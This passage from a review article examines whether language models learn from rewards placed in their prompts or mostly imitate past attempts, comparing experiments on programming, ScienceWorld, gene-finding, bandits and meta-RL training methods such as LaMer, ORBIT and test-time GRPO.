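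Song and colleagues also examined the attention heads in Qwen3-32B, which determine how strongly the model draws on each part of its prompt. For each of 100 creative-writing problems, they randomly labelled each of five past attempts 1 or 10. They then measured how each head's attention to the attempts differed from when every label was 1. This difference correlated with the label in 597 of the 2,048 heads, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Of the 597 heads, 249 gave more attention to attempts labelled 10 and 348 to attempts labelled 1.

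Because the labels were random, the quality of the writing can't explain the result, so the rewards affect the model's attention. The experiment did not measure whether this improved the next answer. The effects may also be small, since with 500 observations per head, a correlation of about 0.09 would be statistically significant but would account for less than 1% of the variation in a head's attention.

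### The evidence for imitation

Kwon and colleagues reversed the rewards. They used ScienceWorld and two sets of short Python problems, MBPP+ and HumanEval+, where the reward is the share of tests that a program passes. The prompt contains raw attempts, each with a single score. Their paper also appears under the title *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, and they count four benchmarks in the abstract but three in the text.

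In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B built up its own record over repeated attempts. Its scores rose in almost the same way whether the rewards were true, reversed, random or missing. Instructions to explore, exploit or reason about the rewards did not change this. Kwon and colleagues compared the final scores on 40 tasks per benchmark, with three runs of each:

| Benchmark | True minus random rewards (95% interval) | True minus no rewards (95% interval) |
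|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, points | −0.8 (−9.4 to 7.9) | 2.0 (−6.7 to 10.6) |
| MBPP+, percentage points | 2.8 (−4.2 to 9.8) | 1.4 (−6.4 to 9.1) |
| HumanEval+, percentage points | 0.5 (−6.4 to 7.5) | 3.7 (−5.6 to 13.0) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the intervals are wide. On HumanEval+, the data are consistent with true rewards lowering the score by as much as 5.6 points or raising it by as much as 13.0. Kwon and colleagues therefore call the conditions indistinguishable and do not claim that the effect is zero. The tests also leave out reversed rewards, which should have the largest effect if the model learns from rewards.

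Reversed rewards did lead to lower scores than true ones in one version of the ScienceWorld experiment, where Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers with "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" and "success". Part of the problem may therefore be that small models make poor use of bare numbers. However, scores did not fall steadily as the record of attempts with reversed rewards grew, which Kwon and colleagues take as a sign that imitation still masked the effect of the reward.

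A model that builds its own record can have early good or bad luck that affects everything afterwards. Fixed records avoid this. Kwon and colleagues gave models ready-made sets of attempts and classified 360 pairs of a task and a model:

- 14 were reward-sensitive.
- 133 improved regardless of the reward.
- 213 did not improve.

The 213 tasks with no improvement are of little use for finding its cause. In about one in ten of the other 147, the improvement depended on the reward. The share was higher when the model built its own record, and in that setting reward-sensitive tasks accounted for half of the improvement on MBPP+. With only three runs per task, however, chance could have had a large effect on these results.

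### What makes a model repeat an attempt

To measure imitation directly, Kwon and colleagues calculated how much more likely an attempt becomes when the prompt includes it. For an attempt τ that is n tokens long, the measure is

(1/n) × [log P(τ | record with τ) − log P(τ | record without τ)].

They applied it to the lowest-scoring and the highest-scoring attempt in a record of ten:

| Rewards in the record | Lowest-scoring attempt | Highest-scoring attempt |
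|---|---|---|
| None | 0.416 | 0.162 |
| True | 0.360 | 0.173 |
| Reversed for this attempt only | 0.474 | 0.146 |
| Reversed for all attempts | 0.494 | 0.151 |

If the logarithms are natural, 0.416 means that showing the worst attempt made each of its tokens about 1.5 times as likely, on average. A true low score weakened this effect and a false high score strengthened it, as expected if the model learns from the reward. But the score changed the measure by at most 0.058, or 14% of 0.416, compared with a record without rewards. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model responds to the reward, but that imitation has a larger effect.

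The 14% figure depends on which conditions are compared. Reversing all the rewards shifted the measure by 0.078, which is more than the stated maximum. The gap between a true low score and a false high one is 0.114, or 27% of 0.416. These effects are still much smaller than the effect of showing the attempt, but they are not negligible.

Kwon and colleagues also counted how often the model reproduced an attempt exactly. Without rewards, it copied the worst attempt in 3.1% of its answers and the best in 1.8%. With true rewards, it copied the worst in 2.5% and the best in 3.0%. The rewards changed each rate by about one percentage point or less, but with them the model copied the best attempt more often than the worst.

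Position had a larger effect. Moving the best attempt to the end of the record raised its copying rate from 3.0% to 13.2%, and adding five extra copies of it raised the rate to 22.8%. The same changes hardly affected the worst attempt, whose copying rate stayed below 4%. The effect of position must therefore depend on the attempt's label or its quality. Moving a good attempt with a false low score to the end would help to show which.

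Labels and instructions did little to reduce copying. The model's answer matched an attempt in the record 30.5% of the time, compared with 16.3% when it saw only the problem. Labelling every attempt a failure lowered the rate to about 27%, and telling the model not to imitate the failures left it at about 30%. Replacing the raw attempts with written reflections lowered it to about 12%.

When the model wrote a short thought before answering, it copied the best attempt in 5.7% of its answers and the worst in 1.3%, compared with 3.0% and 2.5% without the thought. This suggests that reasoning may help a model choose what to imitate. The difference could also come from the model judging the programs' quality for itself.

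Exact copying is only indirect evidence about improvement, because a copy of an old attempt can't score higher than the original. Most answers were not copies, and the measure doesn't show what information from the record the model used when it wrote something new.

### Scrambled attempts and attempts at other tasks

Kwon and colleagues then looked for the part of an attempt that helps. They gave Qwen3.5-9B fixed records of ten attempts and measured the average reward of its next answer:

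| Attempts in the record | MBPP | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples for the same task | 0.250 | −32.5 |
| The model's own record from a full run | 0.245 | −42.2 |
| That record with the middle parts shuffled | 0.243 | −38.6 |
| Attempts spliced together from two others | 0.251 | −39.7 |
| That record with a syntax error added to each program | 0.242 | – |
| Attempts at a different task | 0.122 | −43.0 |
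| Random valid actions or code fragments | 0.102 | −68.2 |

(ScienceWorld averages can be negative because a serious mistake can cost 100 points.)

Independent samples worked at least as well as a record the model had built up while seeing rewards. An agent that learns from reward should produce better attempts over time, so this result is evidence that the model was not learning this way. Damaging the attempts made no clear difference, even though most of the spliced programs could not run. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the attempts' surface form matters more than their meaning, as long as they are real attempts at the current task.

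The programming results also allow a milder interpretation, that the model reuses code from the prompt whether or not the program runs. A program with one extra token still contains nearly all of a solution, and a program spliced from two solutions still contains useful lines from both. In ScienceWorld, the evidence that the attempts must come from the same task is weak. The model scored −43.0 when given attempts at a different task and −42.2 when given its own record, with a standard deviation of about 3 to 4 points for each.

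### Labels in few-shot prompts and rewards in records

Kwon and colleagues see the same pattern in few-shot prompts, which worked almost as well with random labels as with correct ones in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). On this view, a reward in a record of attempts is like a label in a list of examples, and most of the benefit comes from the rest of the prompt.

The comparison is imperfect because a label is an example of the answer the model has to give, while a reward is not. If a prompt labels happy film reviews "negative", the model can follow the pattern by writing "negative" after the next happy review. To use a reward, it has to compare several attempts, work out what earned the higher score, and apply it in a new attempt. Rewards might therefore have less effect than labels, even in a model that can use them.

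Later work also limited the 2022 finding. Jerry Wei and colleagues, in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), reversed the labels instead of randomising them. Small models mostly kept to the label meanings they had learned in training, while large models could follow the reversed labels. If rewards work as labels do, they should also affect larger models more. The open models Kwon and colleagues tested had 4 to 9 billion parameters, and none of the models they tested is known to exceed 100 billion.

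### Tasks in which the score carries the information

In the label-learning experiments by Monea and colleagues, feedback matters more than in programming, because an earlier guess does not reveal whether it was correct. They write that removing or swapping the feedback left negligible gains, but this fits only some of their results. In the version that samples past answers at random, Llama 3.1 8B changed as follows:

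| Feedback in the prompt | Banking77: accuracy at the end | CLINC150: accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| True, for right and wrong answers | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| Right and wrong swapped | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| None | 30.8% | 38.8% |

The model started at 17.2% on Banking77 and 24.6% on CLINC150, so it made almost half of its gain without any feedback. It probably learned from the label names, since earlier answers show which labels exist and what kinds of question go with them, and the model made no gain without feedback when the labels were meaningless codes. How much the same model depends on feedback can therefore vary with how much it can learn from the attempts alone.

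Laboratory experiments are a harder test because the model already knows a lot about the options. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) asked language models to find genes that strongly affect the cell when switched off, choosing 128 genes in each of five rounds. They took the results from existing data and, in one of two conditions, randomly shuffled them among the tested genes. Across five datasets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 53 such genes with true results and 54 with shuffled ones. Two smaller open models showed no benefit from true results either. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the models relied on prior knowledge and did not learn from the experiments.

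Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, repeated this kind of test with newer models and a different dataset. Each campaign had ten rounds of 100 genes, chosen from about 8,000, and the results are averages over 100 campaigns:

| Feedback | Genes found by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Genes found by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1 | 20.4 |
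| True | 21.8 | 29.3 |
| Hits and misses shuffled within each round | not tested | 18.4 |

The shuffled prompts contained the same genes and the same number of hits, so Sonnet 4.6's gain came from the correct pairing of genes with results. When one gene in a related group had an effect, the model went on to test the others.

The improvement for Sonnet 4.5 was not significant. Wainrib and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability before feedback helps, but part of that ability is following instructions. About 45% of the genes that Sonnet 4.5 proposed were not on the list of available genes, compared with 9% for Sonnet 4.6. The program replaced them with random genes, so Sonnet 4.5 may have learned more than its results show. The program also listed the most common opening letters of the successful genes' names in each prompt, so the model did not have to find every pattern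 itself.

*Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) similarly reports that a range of language models all did worse at finding genes when the prompt left out which earlier choices had been hits.

In *ReplayLens*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) most cleanly separate the effect of scores from the effect of their positions in the prompt. They gave GPT-6 Astra a history of 24 scored choices among four ways of selecting training data, then asked it to choose again. They either swapped scores between options or moved whole records, keeping each option with its score. Swapping scores changed the model's choice about 81% of the time, after correcting for random variation, while moving whole records never changed it. The model always chose the option with the highest average score.

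False scores also had lasting effects. In one task, GPT-6 Astra read eight earlier results, ran three experiments, and submitted a final design. Its average score fell from 0.618 with the true history to 0.359 with swapped scores. A random search scored higher, at 0.443, when it started from the same false history, chose three experiments at random, and submitted the design with the highest recorded score.

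Xu and colleagues found the same dependence in a debugging task, where the model chose from 12 patches for each of 24 bugs. Swapping the scores of four earlier patches changed the model's first choice in about 60% of runs and its final choice in about 17%. The average score on hidden tests fell from 1.000 to 0.875. Moving whole records, so that each patch kept its own score, did not change any final choice.

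These results show that a strong model can base its decisions on reward even in a programming task. But the model chose from a menu of ready-made patches, and the researchers designed the main histories so that different rules would lead to different choices. A model that writes its own program can also borrow lines from a failed attempt, which this setup did not allow.

### Why the main studies may disagree

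Song and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues both put raw attempts and rewards into the prompt, but their experiments differ in nearly every other respect:

| | Song and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the reward tests | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and a small Gemini model |
| Usual instruction | Alternate between a new approach and a higher reward | Use the record to do the task again |
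| Attempts in the prompt | All that fit, from up to 50 trials or more | Ten in programming, all earlier episodes in ScienceWorld |
| Rewards | Often one for each step | One for each attempt |
| Changes to the rewards | All zero, or removed with a new instruction | Reversed, random, removed or all zero |
| Main measure | Best score so far | Average score of the current attempt |

Rewards for single steps are easier to use, because they show which part of an attempt went wrong. The instructions probably explain less, since Kwon and colleagues found little change when they told the models to explore or exploit. But the researchers usually requested only code or a single action, without an explanation, and the open models had little chance to compare attempts in writing before answering.

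The studies share one benchmark, ScienceWorld, but their models started at very different levels. GPT-4.1 mini scored 69 out of 100 with a standard prompting method in Song and colleagues' experiments, while Qwen3.5-9B's average scores were negative in Kwon and colleagues' tests with fixed records. A model that rarely makes good progress has few successes to learn from, even if it can use a reward.

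Both measures can also mislead. Best-so-far scores favour varied attempts. An average of current scores can hide useful exploration, because telling the model to try something new often lowers its next score.

Kwon and colleagues limit their conclusion to raw attempts. They exclude methods that turn experience into written reflections or reusable skills, and models trained specifically to learn from rewards in context. They also say that other prompts might make the reward matter more, as the version with words instead of numbers suggests.

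### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Neither study changed only the match between attempts and scores across a wide range of model sizes. An experiment that did so could work as follows:

1. Choose a family of models in several sizes, including one above 100 billion parameters, and test each with and without written reasoning.
2. Collect one set of good and bad attempts for each task, and use the same set in every condition.
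3. Show these attempts with true scores, with the scores swapped between attempts, with reversed scores and with no scores. Add a condition with no attempts.
4. Put the attempts in a new random order each time, so that position can't favour the good ones.
5. Draw several new answers in each condition and average their true scores.
6. Repeat the test with 2, 10 and 50 attempts in the prompt.

Swapping has an advantage over setting every score to 0, because the prompt still contains the same attempts and the same numbers. The share of the improvement that depends on matching them correctly is

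(S_true − S_swapped) / (S_true − S_none),

where S_true and S_swapped are the average results with true and swapped scores, and S_none is the average without any attempts. The share would be near 0 for pure imitation and near 1 if the attempts helped only through their scores. It can exceed 1 if false scores do harm. For Sonnet 4.6 in Wainrib and colleagues' gene experiments, it is (29.3 − 18.4) / (29.3 − 20.4), or about 1.2. For Llama on Banking77, with missing feedback in place of swapped feedback, it is about 0.5. The main experiments by Kwon and colleagues suggest a figure near 0, though with a wide margin of error.

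The tasks should differ in how much the model can learn from an attempt without seeing its score. For example, each programming problem could have an ordinary version and one with an unstated requirement, such as returning a list in descending order. Past programs would be useful in the ordinary version whatever their scores, but in the other version the model could tell which programs met the requirement only from their scores. If true and swapped scores led to the same results even there, the model could hardly be learning from the reward.

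The experiment would also need more tasks than the 40 per benchmark that Kwon and colleagues used. Their interval for the difference between true and missing rewards on HumanEval+ extends about 9 points either side of the estimate. Four times as many tasks would roughly halve that margin, enough to detect an effect of 5 points but not one much smaller.

Fixed records can't show whether rewards lead a model to make more useful attempts. In a second stage, each model would therefore build its own record, with either true or swapped scores, and the researchers would judge each new attempt by its true score in both conditions. If the rewards guide exploration, the gap in true scores between the two conditions should widen as the record grows.

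## Does changing the weights as well give better results?

Changing the weights usually helps, but how much depends on when they change. Training a language model beforehand to learn over several attempts can greatly improve its later attempts, even in games it has never played. Updating the weights while the model works has helped less. In the most direct comparison, on 109 tasks, weight updates alone raised the average success rate from 28.8% to 37.0%. Putting past attempts in the prompt instead raised it to 49.4%, and doing both raised it to 51.6%.

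### The gap between knowing and doing

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied why prompted models explore poorly, using Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. With ten buttons and 50 presses, the smallest model tried 40% of the buttons on average and the two larger ones tried 65%. The models had mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten presses.

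The smallest model also tended to repeat whatever was most common in its record. When one button dominated, the model pressed it again up to 96% of the time, even if its rewards were low. The largest model did so only 14% of the time. This is an extreme case of the imitation that Kwon and colleagues later measured in programming.

In another test, the researchers told the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each button's score and press the button with the highest score. It calculated the correct button 87% of the time. But it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried 58% of the time, and the button it had calculated to be best only 21% of the time.

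Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning on bandits of the same kind. Each model wrote out its reasoning before each press, and training reinforced the reasoning and the choice together. After 30,000 updates, regret had fallen for both models. The share of buttons that the smallest model tried had risen by 12 percentage points, but it still explored too little. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen choices that a model sometimes makes, so a model that rarely tries a new button has few chances to learn that doing so can earn more reward.

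Giving the model a bonus of 1 during training each time it tried a new button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. The biggest improvement came from having the program try every button once at the start, after which the 27-billion-parameter model almost matched UCB. This suggests the model could use good evidence but did not collect enough of it.

Imitation also worked. After training on 32,000 runs of UCB, the smallest model had about the same regret as UCB, a stronger result than Nie and colleagues got by fine-tuning Gemini on such runs. But this approach, like Duan and colleagues' imitation of the Gittins index, requires an algorithm that already solves the task.

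### Crossing a frozen lake

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on Frozen Lake, a game with several steps. An agent crosses a small grid, without seeing the map, to reach a goal worth 1 point. Falling into a hole ends the episode. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent first played 250 maps to produce the training data. Llama then learned to estimate the future reward of each move from a record of many episodes on the same map. The episodes were in random order, so the model could not simply imitate a player that was getting better, as models do in Algorithm Distillation.

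On 50 new maps, the agent reached the goal about 10% of the time at first, and Rentschler and Roberts report a 900% improvement over the next 30 episodes. Part of that rise comes from the test procedure, in which the program chose every move at random at the start and gradually handed control to the model over the first 20 episodes. The starting score is therefore close to that of a random walk, and it would probably have risen somewhat as the random moves stopped, even if the model had learned nothing from the record.

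A second test gives better evidence of learning. When the map changed without warning after episode 30, the agent's score dropped and then recovered almost completely, apparently without another round of forced random moves. The agent could also combine experiences. Given one path that led to a hole and a second that crossed the first and led to the goal, it switched paths in all five trials. It improved less on maps larger than any in training.

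The model performed poorly when it controlled its own moves from the start. It nearly always avoided the holes, but it often walked the same loop until it ran out of time. Rentschler and Roberts proposed rewarding a move for its effect on later episodes, so that exploration could earn reward even when the current episode failed. In the published version, they describe their results as "proof-of-concept findings".

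### LaMer: credit for what an attempt makes possible

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* introduced LaMer in December 2025. LaMer trains a language model with that kind of reward. RL² had done much the same for small recurrent networks, but LaMer starts from a model that can already read and reason, and it adds written reflection in the style of Reflexion. The model gets up to three attempts at a task, with its earlier attempts and reflections in the prompt, and stops once it succeeds. A reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the weights, crediting each action with both immediate and later rewards, and each reflection with the rewards from the next attempt.

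The credit for an action in episode n is

(reward from the rest of episode n) + γ × (reward of episode n + 1) + γ² × (reward of episode n + 2) + …

where γ is a discount factor between episodes, usually 0.6. A second discount factor applies within each episode.

Suppose success is worth 10 points, as it was in training, and an agent can use one of two strategies. It can guess, which succeeds 20% of the time on each attempt and teaches it nothing. Or it can spend the first attempt exploring, which earns nothing but gives it a 90% chance on each later attempt. If the agent stops once it succeeds, and discounting within episodes is ignored, the expected credit is:

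| γ | Guess every time | Explore first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 3.4 | 5.7 |

Ordinary training on single episodes corresponds to γ = 0 and favours guessing, whereas at γ = 0.6 exploring earns more reward than guessing. A higher γ isn't always better, because it reduces the advantage of succeeding early. In the experiments, 0.6 worked best for Sokoban and Webshop, and 0.9 was better for MineSweeper.

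Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and Webshop is the simulated shop where Reflexion had shown no sign of improvement. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on each game separately and compared LaMer with the strongest of four ordinary reinforcement learning methods. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

| | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, first attempt | 41.6 | 52.0 | 73.4 |
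| LaMer, first attempt | 42.4 | 44.1 | 67.8 |
| Ordinary training, within three attempts | 44.1 | 55.1 | 75.2 |
| The same, with past attempts and reflections in the prompt | 47.9 | 60.4 | 74.0 |
| LaMer, within three attempts | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

After three attempts, LaMer leads ordinary training by about 12 points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract gives 11%, 14% and 19%, with the last two swapped.) In a fairer comparison, where the ordinary model also gets the record of its attempts, the leads are 8, 14 and 15 points. This shows that a record in the prompt helps little if the model has trained only on single episodes. Without any training, Qwen3-4B solved at most 13% of the tasks in any of the three games, even with Reflexion.

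LaMer's lower first-attempt scores on MineSweeper and Webshop would be expected if the model has learned to explore first. But the three-attempt scores count the best result so far, so more varied attempts can also raise them. LaMer's attempts were more varied than those of the ordinary model, which tended to repeat itself. Running the trained LaMer model with an empty memory would show how much of its improvement comes from variety alone, but the paper reports no such test.

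The contents of the memory clearly matter, though. The researchers trained one version of LaMer with only the transcripts in memory and another with only the reflections:

| Memory | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Reflections alone gave the best results in all three games. The researchers suggest this is because reflections are more concise and focused than transcripts. Kwon and colleagues found that reflections reduce copying, which may also help explain the result, since failed attempts are poor examples to copy.

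LaMer uses the same number of attempts per update as ordinary training, but the current implementation takes about twice as long because each attempt can start only after the previous one ends. Ordinary training can run all its attempts at once.

### Harder boards and unfamiliar games

Both models did worse when the boards had more boxes or mines than either had seen in training. LaMer still led by 10 points on the hardest Sokoban boards and by 5 on the hardest MineSweeper boards.

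They also trained models on four kinds of household task in ALFWorld and tested them on two others. When the task was to cool an object and put it somewhere, models trained with LaMer succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training. When it was to find and place two objects, the rates were 50.2% and 36.0%. The test tasks share a lot with the training tasks, which included heating an object and putting it somewhere.

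Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, ran a stricter test with a method called ORBIT. They trained Qwen3-8B on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. They then tested it on two games it had never played, a maze in which the player sees only the neighbouring squares and Mastermind, in which the player works out a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess. The model played three episodes of each task in both training and testing, and its training reward was the number of episodes it won.

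Mastermind shows why memory between episodes matters here. Each episode allows only three guesses, so a player who forgets everything has three guesses to find the sequence, while one who remembers has up to nine. These are the success rates in the third episode:

| | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22% | 27% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

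These scores count only the third attempt, so variety among the attempts can't raise them the way it can raise LaMer's. Ordinary training on the same five games helped in the maze but made the model slightly worse at Mastermind. With ORBIT, the success rate rose from one episode to the next in both games, so the model improved in context at games it hadn't been trained on.

In the maze, ORBIT explored only slightly more than the ordinary model. After a failed first episode, ORBIT visited 4.7 new squares on average in the second, compared with 4.1 for the ordinary model and 1.6 for the untrained model. Some of ORBIT's advantage may therefore come from using its earlier observations better.

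ORBIT keeps only raw transcripts in the prompt, the format that worked worst for LaMer on Sokoban. It probably still succeeded because its model reasons before each move. In one maze, the model reviewed its two failures without being told to and then took a different route. LaMer's model played without its thinking mode, so it may have needed a separate reflection step.

A version with 14 billion parameters matched GPT-5.2 on average across the two test games. That result may overstate ORBIT's performance, because when Lin and colleagues compared model sizes, they chose each model's checkpoint by its results on the test games. They also tested on only two games, both short puzzles with hidden information, like most of the training games.

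*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to games against other agents. It trains the model only on the reward of the final episode, so the model can use the earlier ones to gather information about its opponents without losing reward.

### Updating the weights on the job

All these models stop changing once training ends. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, tested what happens if the weights keep changing while an agent works. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a series of tasks in each of four environments:

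- 22 bugs to fix in one code repository, from SWE-bench Verified
- 21 file-management tasks in AppWorld, where the agent writes Python to operate apps
- 22 temperature and melting-point measurements in ScienceWorld
- 44 faulty queries to repair for one database, from BIRD-Critic

The agent's score on each task came from 16 attempts, and it couldn't learn from any of them until all 16 were finished. The score therefore depended only on what it had learned from earlier tasks. The agent then usually made another 16 attempts for more experience before moving on. The researchers ran each series of tasks in five random orders.

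One experiment compared raw-trajectory prompting, which puts up to about 76,000 tokens of past attempts and feedback in the prompt, with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which changes the model's weights. In GRPO, the model makes several attempts at a task, and each attempt's reward is compared with the group's average. The weights are then changed to make the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed and earn 1 point each, a success counts as +0.75 and a failure as −0.25. If all 16 fail, each counts as 0, so the model learns nothing from them.

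The success rates, in per cent, were:

| | SWE-bench | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | BIRD-Critic | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Past attempts in the prompt (best version) | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Both | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Putting past attempts in the prompt raised the mean by 20.6 points and GRPO alone raised it by 8.2, but adding GRPO to the best version of the prompt raised it by only 2.2. The combination had a higher mean than the prompt alone in four of the five task orders and scored higher in 14 of the 20 individual series, so the gain is probably real but small. On AppWorld, the combination did worse than past attempts alone. GRPO helped more with less effective prompts, raising the weakest version from 43.5% to 49.8% and improving all 20 series.

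Learning from the prompt is faster because the agent can use an attempt in full on the next task. GRPO makes eight small updates per task, so it may need a longer series of tasks to match the prompt. GRPO alone did slightly better than the best prompt only on BIRD-Critic, which had twice as many tasks as the other environments, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

Some ways of changing the weights made the results worse. Self-distillation trains the model to match a copy of itself that has seen a successful attempt or the feedback. On its own, this lowered the mean to 27.1%, mostly because success on AppWorld fell to 44.8%.

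Mirtaheri and colleagues tested where the combined agent stored what it had learned by removing either its memory or its weight changes and retesting it on tasks it had already seen. In one version, the full agent solved 43.8% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 32.1% without its memory and 23.6% without its weight changes. On AppWorld, the same version kept most of its performance with the memory alone, but with the weight changes alone it did worse than with no learning.

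### Skipped checks

Agents that relied on past attempts worked faster. On AppWorld, they soon rarely looked up how the apps worked, because their earlier attempts contained that information. But they also skipped checks that each new task still required.

The clearest example is BIRD-Critic, where the agent can run queries on the database before it submits a repair. Over a series of tasks, agents with past attempts in the prompt increasingly submitted without running any queries. In the last task of one series, the agent ran no queries in any of its 16 attempts, while the unadapted agent ran at least one in every attempt. Across BIRD-Critic as a whole, including past attempts led to more correct submissions but also more wrong ones.

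Adding GRPO brought many of these checks back. On BIRD-Critic, the share of attempts in which the agent ran a query fell at first, then rose towards its original level. In an AppWorld task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill four ways and request a share from each roommate. With past attempts alone, the agent in one run requested $31.25 from each and submitted. With GRPO as well, it calculated the correct share, $29.75, and read back its requests before submitting. All 16 of its attempts succeeded, compared with 10 without GRPO. It still looked up how the apps worked in general much less often than an agent with no memory.

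A plausible explanation is that GRPO compares attempts that share the same prompt. If the attempts that check their work succeed more often, GRPO makes checking more likely, even if the examples in the prompt encourage the agent to skip it. Mirtaheri and colleagues did not make the agent check its work or prevent it from doing so, so their results don't show that checking caused the gains.

A grader can also pass an attempt that skipped a required step. In a ScienceWorld task, the agent had to melt some chocolate, measure its temperature and choose a box according to the result. In one attempt, the unadapted agent never heated the chocolate but still passed, because its reading of 10°C led to the right box. GRPO would have reinforced that attempt as a success.

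### Keeping every attempt or only the successes

Mirtaheri and colleagues compared two rules for choosing which attempts go into the prompt. "All" keeps the best attempt from each round of 16, even if it failed. "Successful" keeps at most one attempt per task, and only if it succeeded. They combined each rule with two ways of handling a full prompt, either dropping the oldest attempts or adding no more. Without weight updates, the success rates were:

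| Attempts kept | When the prompt is full | SWE-bench | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | BIRD-Critic | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Drop the oldest | 39.4 | 66.9 | 50.3 | 28.5 | 46.3 |
| Successful | Drop the oldest | 35.1 | 77.9 | 46.1 | 32.6 | 47.9 |
| All | Add no more | 35.6 | 62.6 | 48.0 | 27.9 | 43.5 |
| Successful | Add no more | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |

Keeping only successful attempts helped on AppWorld and BIRD-Critic, hurt on SWE-bench, and had mixed effects on ScienceWorld. Under this rule, a program outside the model uses the reward to filter which attempts the model sees, so the model can benefit even if it merely imitates its examples. Monea and colleagues' label-learning method worked in much the same way once it dropped the wrong answers.

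On SWE-bench, the unadapted agent solved only 13.4% of the bugs, so keeping only successful attempts leaves fewer to choose from. A failed attempt can still show where the relevant code is and how to run the tests, which may be why keeping failures worked better there.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing failures. "All" can keep two attempts per task, so the prompt fills up sooner and covers fewer tasks. On SWE-bench, when the program stopped adding attempts once the prompt was full, the "All" version ended with attempts from only about three earlier tasks. "All" also uses the reward to some extent, because it keeps the highest-scoring attempt. Keeping one random attempt per task would show more clearly how much the filter contributes.

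### When experience from other tasks helps

Kwon and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B's average reward on short Python problems was half as high when the prompt contained attempts at a different task as when it contained attempts at the same task. Mirtaheri and colleagues used the same model, and its success rose sharply even though the prompt for every scored attempt contained only other tasks.

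This is probably because their tasks share an environment. An attempt to fix one bug in a repository also shows how the code is organised, which helps with the next bug, whereas a program that sorts a list contains little of use for a separate problem about prime numbers. The agent's behaviour fits this explanation, since it spent less time looking up code, apps and rooms as its record grew.

Some of the tasks were also very similar. The 21 AppWorld tasks came from seven templates with three variants each, and the ScienceWorld series had only two kinds of measurement, so an agent could sometimes reuse most of an earlier solution. Such reuse can't explain the result on SWE-bench, where each task was a different bug and the best version of the prompt nearly tripled the success rate.

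A memory can sometimes help even in a different environment from the one it came from. With a memory from another environment, the agent did worse on AppWorld but better on SWE-bench, whichever of the other three environments the memory came from. The unadapted agent sometimes kept testing on SWE-bench until it ran out of turns, so examples of any kind of finished work may have helped it submit in time. The researchers did not identify the cause, and they tested only two agents from each environment, both trained on the same task order.

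## What do the surveys establish?

Surveys of the field describe well how researchers train these networks, what they put in the context and which tasks they use as tests. They don't establish what the networks compute, and they contain few numbers on how large the improvements are.

### Six surveys with different subjects

Of six surveys that discuss in-context reinforcement learning, only two focus on it. Moeini and colleagues published the first in February 2025. They mainly cover work that followed Algorithm Distillation, most of which uses networks trained specifically to learn in context. They define in-context reinforcement learning as an agent using additional context, such as its history of observations and actions, to solve new tasks without changing its weights.

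The second survey, by Run and Ding (July 2026), covers tasks that change while the agent is working on them. It includes language models only as "bridge cases", when the model's actions and the resulting feedback affect its later decisions, so a chatbot that just remembers a user's name doesn't count.

In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Beck, Vuorio and colleagues cover the wider field of learning to reinforcement learn. They searched the proceedings of major machine-learning conferences from 2017 to 2022. A journal published the work in 2025 as *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. Their definition includes any method that learns all or part of a reinforcement learning algorithm, including some that change the weights during a new task. MAML, for example, learns starting weights that can be adapted to a new task in a few gradient steps.

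Dong and colleagues survey learning from solved examples in a prompt. In their formal definition, the model chooses the answer y with the highest score f(y, C, x), where x is the new question and C contains the examples and any instructions. The definition includes no reward and no action whose result the model sees, so findings from this literature don't necessarily apply to learning by trial and error.

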